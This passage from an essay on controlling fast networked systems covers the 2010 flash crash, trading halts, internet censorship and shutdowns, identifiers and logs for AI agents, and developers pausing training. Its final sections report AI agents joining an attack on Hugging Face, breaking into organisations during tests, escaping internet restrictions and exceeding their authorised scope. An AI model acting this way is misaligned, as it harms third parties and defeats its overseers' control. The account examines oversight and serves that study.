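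A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, *S*(*t*) the number the program sells in minute *t*, and *k* the number of times fast traders resell each of those contracts within the minute. Then

*S*(*t* + 1) = 0.09 · [*B* + (1 + *k*) · *S*(*t*)]

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, the program's selling rate settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If traders resell each contract five times, it settles at about 1,960, and if they resell it nine times, at 9,000. Above roughly ten resales, it never settles. The program's designers had used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, but part of that volume came from the program's own sales and the resales that followed.

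In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 a safeguard in the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms' programs had stopped because the prices looked wrong, and people had to decide whether to restart them. With few serious offers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Afterwards the exchanges provided a kind of appeal by cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

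CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the weight the regulators put on one seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the period when it was selling. The regulators' figures give this objection some support, because the seller's program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, when the price was recovering. But the same order can do far more harm when buyers are scarce. CME Group also said that its credit controls, order limits and other safeguards had operated as designed. If so, a market can crash even when the exchange's software has no faults.

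In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with misleading other traders' programs by placing large orders he meant to cancel, both on the day of the crash and on other days. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The authorities took almost five years to charge him, whereas the market had fallen and recovered in half an hour.

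### Faster than people can react

A person could in principle have stepped in on 6 May, since the fall took several minutes, but many price swings are over before anyone can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched price records accurate to a thousandth of a second for *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They counted a crash or spike as extreme if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us* gives their total as 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

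Such events were much more common when they were too brief for people to respond. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, put the threshold at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and his colleagues concluded that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase" in which it behaves differently.

Newer data make this explanation less convincing. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 such events in 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, when investors who had bet on a fall had to rush to buy the shares back. Most events came just after the main session opened or closed, and the largest jumps tended to involve little trading. The researchers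 therefore think the usual cause is a thin market, though they don't rule out other causes. In a thin market, cancelling an offer can leave a gap in prices, and the next order jumps across it. A person can cause such a jump as easily as a program can.

Whichever explanation is right, the 2012 paper's conclusion still applies. With no controller acting in real time, safety depends on choosing the trading rules carefully beforehand.

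### Trading halts

In 1988 exchanges agreed on one such rule, which stops all trading after very large falls. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* traces it to the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Before 2020 the rule stopped trading only once, in 1997. The fall on 6 May 2010 wasn't large enough to trigger it.

Regulators and exchanges then tightened the rule. Since 2013, all share trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The exchanges also block trades in any share outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five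 minutes. These limits can prevent some extreme trades, however fast the trading, because nobody has to decide anything while the price is moving.

The bands have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they set off 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares in hundreds of companies, and traders who couldn't price or trade those shares didn't know what the funds were worth. Some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held. On 3 June 2024 an error in the published bands, possibly from a software update, contributed to trades that made Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appear to have lost 99.97 per cent of its value. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades. This is the fragility that Grimmelmann warned of, here in the safeguard itself.

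The market-wide halt got its hardest test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Trading opens at 9:30 a.m.

| Date | Fall reached 7% at | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the companies in the index had begun trading. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that all four halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its own safeguard. It found one mismatch between the limits for futures, 5 per cent overnight, and shares, 7 per cent during the day. CME Group later raised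 the overnight limit to 7 per cent.

Nobody can say how those days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four, the market closed below the level that triggered the halt, unsurprisingly, since investors had good reason to think that a pandemic would damage the economy. A pause helps more when trading itself causes most of the fall, as in 2010. CME Group pointed out that E-minis stopped falling at the five-second pause, while shares, which had no pause, kept falling.

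A halt may also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect a halt at 7 per cent to stop them selling, they have a reason to sell at 6 per cent. This is known as the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls of March 2020 seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. But halts happen only on days when prices fall that far, so one would expect rapid falls just before them even without a magnet effect. WFE Research, part of the exchanges' international trade body, studied the same halts and found instead that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just beforehand.

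Theory gives some support to the worry. MIT Sloan describes a model by Hui Chen and his co-authors in which a market's prices are generally lower with a halt rule than without one. The most striking case is from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On the rule's fourth day, the market fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour, and after the pause it took only a minute or two to reach 7. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone who didn't sell at once risked having to wait until the next day. The American thresholds are 6 or 7 percentage points apart, which may be why nothing similar happened in 2020.

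The American rules became permanent in 2022. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 lost 6 per cent without reaching the first threshold.

### Switching off a country's internet

A trading halt affects a known list of exchanges and ends after a few minutes. Controlling the whole internet within a country's borders is harder, and governments that want to do so either filter the traffic or cut it off.

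Pagallo (2015), in *Good Onlife Governance*, describes China's system of filters and detours, which keeps users on a path the state has approved. Equipment on the links to other countries checks where traffic is going and drops connections to forbidden sites. A user can get around this with a VPN, which encrypts her traffic and sends it through a computer abroad, though China tries to block VPNs too.

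China's internet filter works partly because most people don't try hard to get past it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But when the researchers paid some of the students for a few months to answer questions about foreign news, many of them kept reading it after the payments stopped.

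Sudden blocking can backfire. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that many mainland users got a VPN to reach it, then also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

Filters also hit the wrong targets. In 2008 Pakistan ordered its internet providers to block YouTube. Its main telephone company did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, which was meant for Pakistan but spread to networks abroad. Much of the world couldn't open YouTube for about two hours. In 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram, which kept moving to new addresses at large cloud companies. The regulator blocked more than 15 million addresses, cutting off unrelated shops and other services, and gave up two years later. When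 Russia slowed down Twitter in 2021, its equipment looked for "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, so it also slowed down microsoft.com and reddit.com, whose names also contain "t.co".

Cutting people off from the internet takes less skill. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the most it had recorded in any year until then. Most of the shutdowns affected a region or a single service. In September 2025 the Taliban disconnected almost all of Afghanistan for two days. Banks and airlines had to stop most of their work, and aid agencies lost touch with their staff.

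Internet shutdowns are expensive, though nobody measures their cost well. Top10VPN, a VPN review website with a commercial interest in the subject, estimated that major shutdowns in 2024 cost $7.7 billion. Such estimates multiply a country's output by the length of the shutdown and the internet's assumed share of the economy, so they include purchases that people only postponed.

It isn't even clear that shutdowns keep order. Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that when Egypt cut the internet and mobile phones in January 2011, protest spread to more parts of Cairo because people went outside to find out what was happening. Jan Rydzak found in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) that shutdowns in India tended to come before more violent protest, perhaps because a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot. But governments also cut the internet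 when they expect violence, so the figures can't fully separate cause from effect.

A state can shut down most of a network, but this cuts off hospitals and shops along with the intended target. A more precise control has to distinguish one user from another.

### Name tags and logs for AI agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents identifiers and keeping logs of what they do. An identifier would show a website that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly whose agent it is. A bank that noticed a strange series of payments could then block the agent making them and ask the firm that deployed it for the log, without cutting off every other customer.

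Some technical controls already exist. An agent's operator can sign each request with a secret key, and a website can check the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted traffic, recognises the signatures. In October 2025 the card company Visa announced a similar scheme for agents that shop. As with the keys on Moltbook, a valid signature shows only that the sender has the key, not that the agent is well designed or that its owner is honest.

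An identifier is also useful only if someone acts against agents that lack one, just as number plates would be useless if the police ignored cars without them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most don't disclose by default that they are AI. Their developers have little reason to change this while many websites block declared bots but admit software that looks like a person's browser. Payment firms are in the best position to change it because they can block purchases by agents that don't identify themselves.

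Shared protocols have spread much faster. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within about half a year, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different firms give each other tasks, launched in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. These protocols spread because they save developers work. Safety was a lower priority, and the first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard way for a tool to check who was connecting to it.

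A protocol could carry limits as well as messages. For example, it could require an agent to pass on its spending limit whenever it hands a task to another agent. Evans and colleagues think such protocols may affect agents as much as any law. They also argue that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill a defined role, just as a courtroom works whoever the judge is. That may be true while everything goes well, but after something goes wrong, a victim needs to know whose agent it was.

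Logs also threaten privacy. A full record of what a personal assistant did in a year would include its owner's illnesses, debts and arguments, and thieves and governments would want it. It is probably safest for the deployer to keep the log for a limited time and hand over only what a court orders, though a dishonest deployer could then delete it.

### What a developer can stop

According to reports that OpenAI and METR published in August 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face that July, and OpenAI did not determine that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

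OpenAI then showed that it could stop its own work quickly. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies could do this because they controlled the computers used for training.

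The pauses didn't solve the problem. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the next model it planned to release, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer can therefore halt a run within days of deciding to, even at great cost. But it has to know that something is wrong, and in July finding out took longer than the attack. A pause at one company also doesn't stop training at others.

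A developer loses this power once other people have a copy of the model. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate. Other developers publish their models on purpose. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone with suitable machines can run it, change it or train away its refusals. DeepSeek can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

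Some control over such a model is still possible. The full version of R1 needs several expensive chips, so many users rent a computer from a cloud company, and a court can give orders to that company. Goldsmith described this method for websites, and it has the same weakness here. It will miss people who own the hardware, and there will be more of them as chips get cheaper and smaller models improve.

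### Who controls the controllers

Anyone who can stop a network can also abuse that power. Trading halts are the best supervised of these controls. Their thresholds are public, and the SEC has to approve changes to them. After March 2020, the SEC asked for a study of how the halts had worked.

Censors seldom accept such limits. In January 2020 India's supreme court ruled, in a case about Kashmir, that governments must publish their orders to suspend the internet and may suspend it only when necessary and proportionate. State governments have often failed to publish their orders since then, which makes the orders hard to challenge. China doesn't publish a list of the sites it blocks.

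OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack and published its own account, but OpenAI's managers decided when to pause and when the safeguards were good enough to resume. AI developers know more about their models than any official does, but they also lose money every week they pause.

Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI systems for this work. A labour department's system, for instance, could check whether a company's hiring software discriminates. They doubt that officials using spreadsheets could detect collusion between AI trading systems, and they are probably right that people need machines to inspect systems that work that fast. But models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, as the medical diagnoses showed, so a department that bought its auditing system from the same few suppliers might miss the same problems the company did. The department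 would have to test the system on cases of discrimination that people had already established by other means, and it would need a legal right to the company's records.
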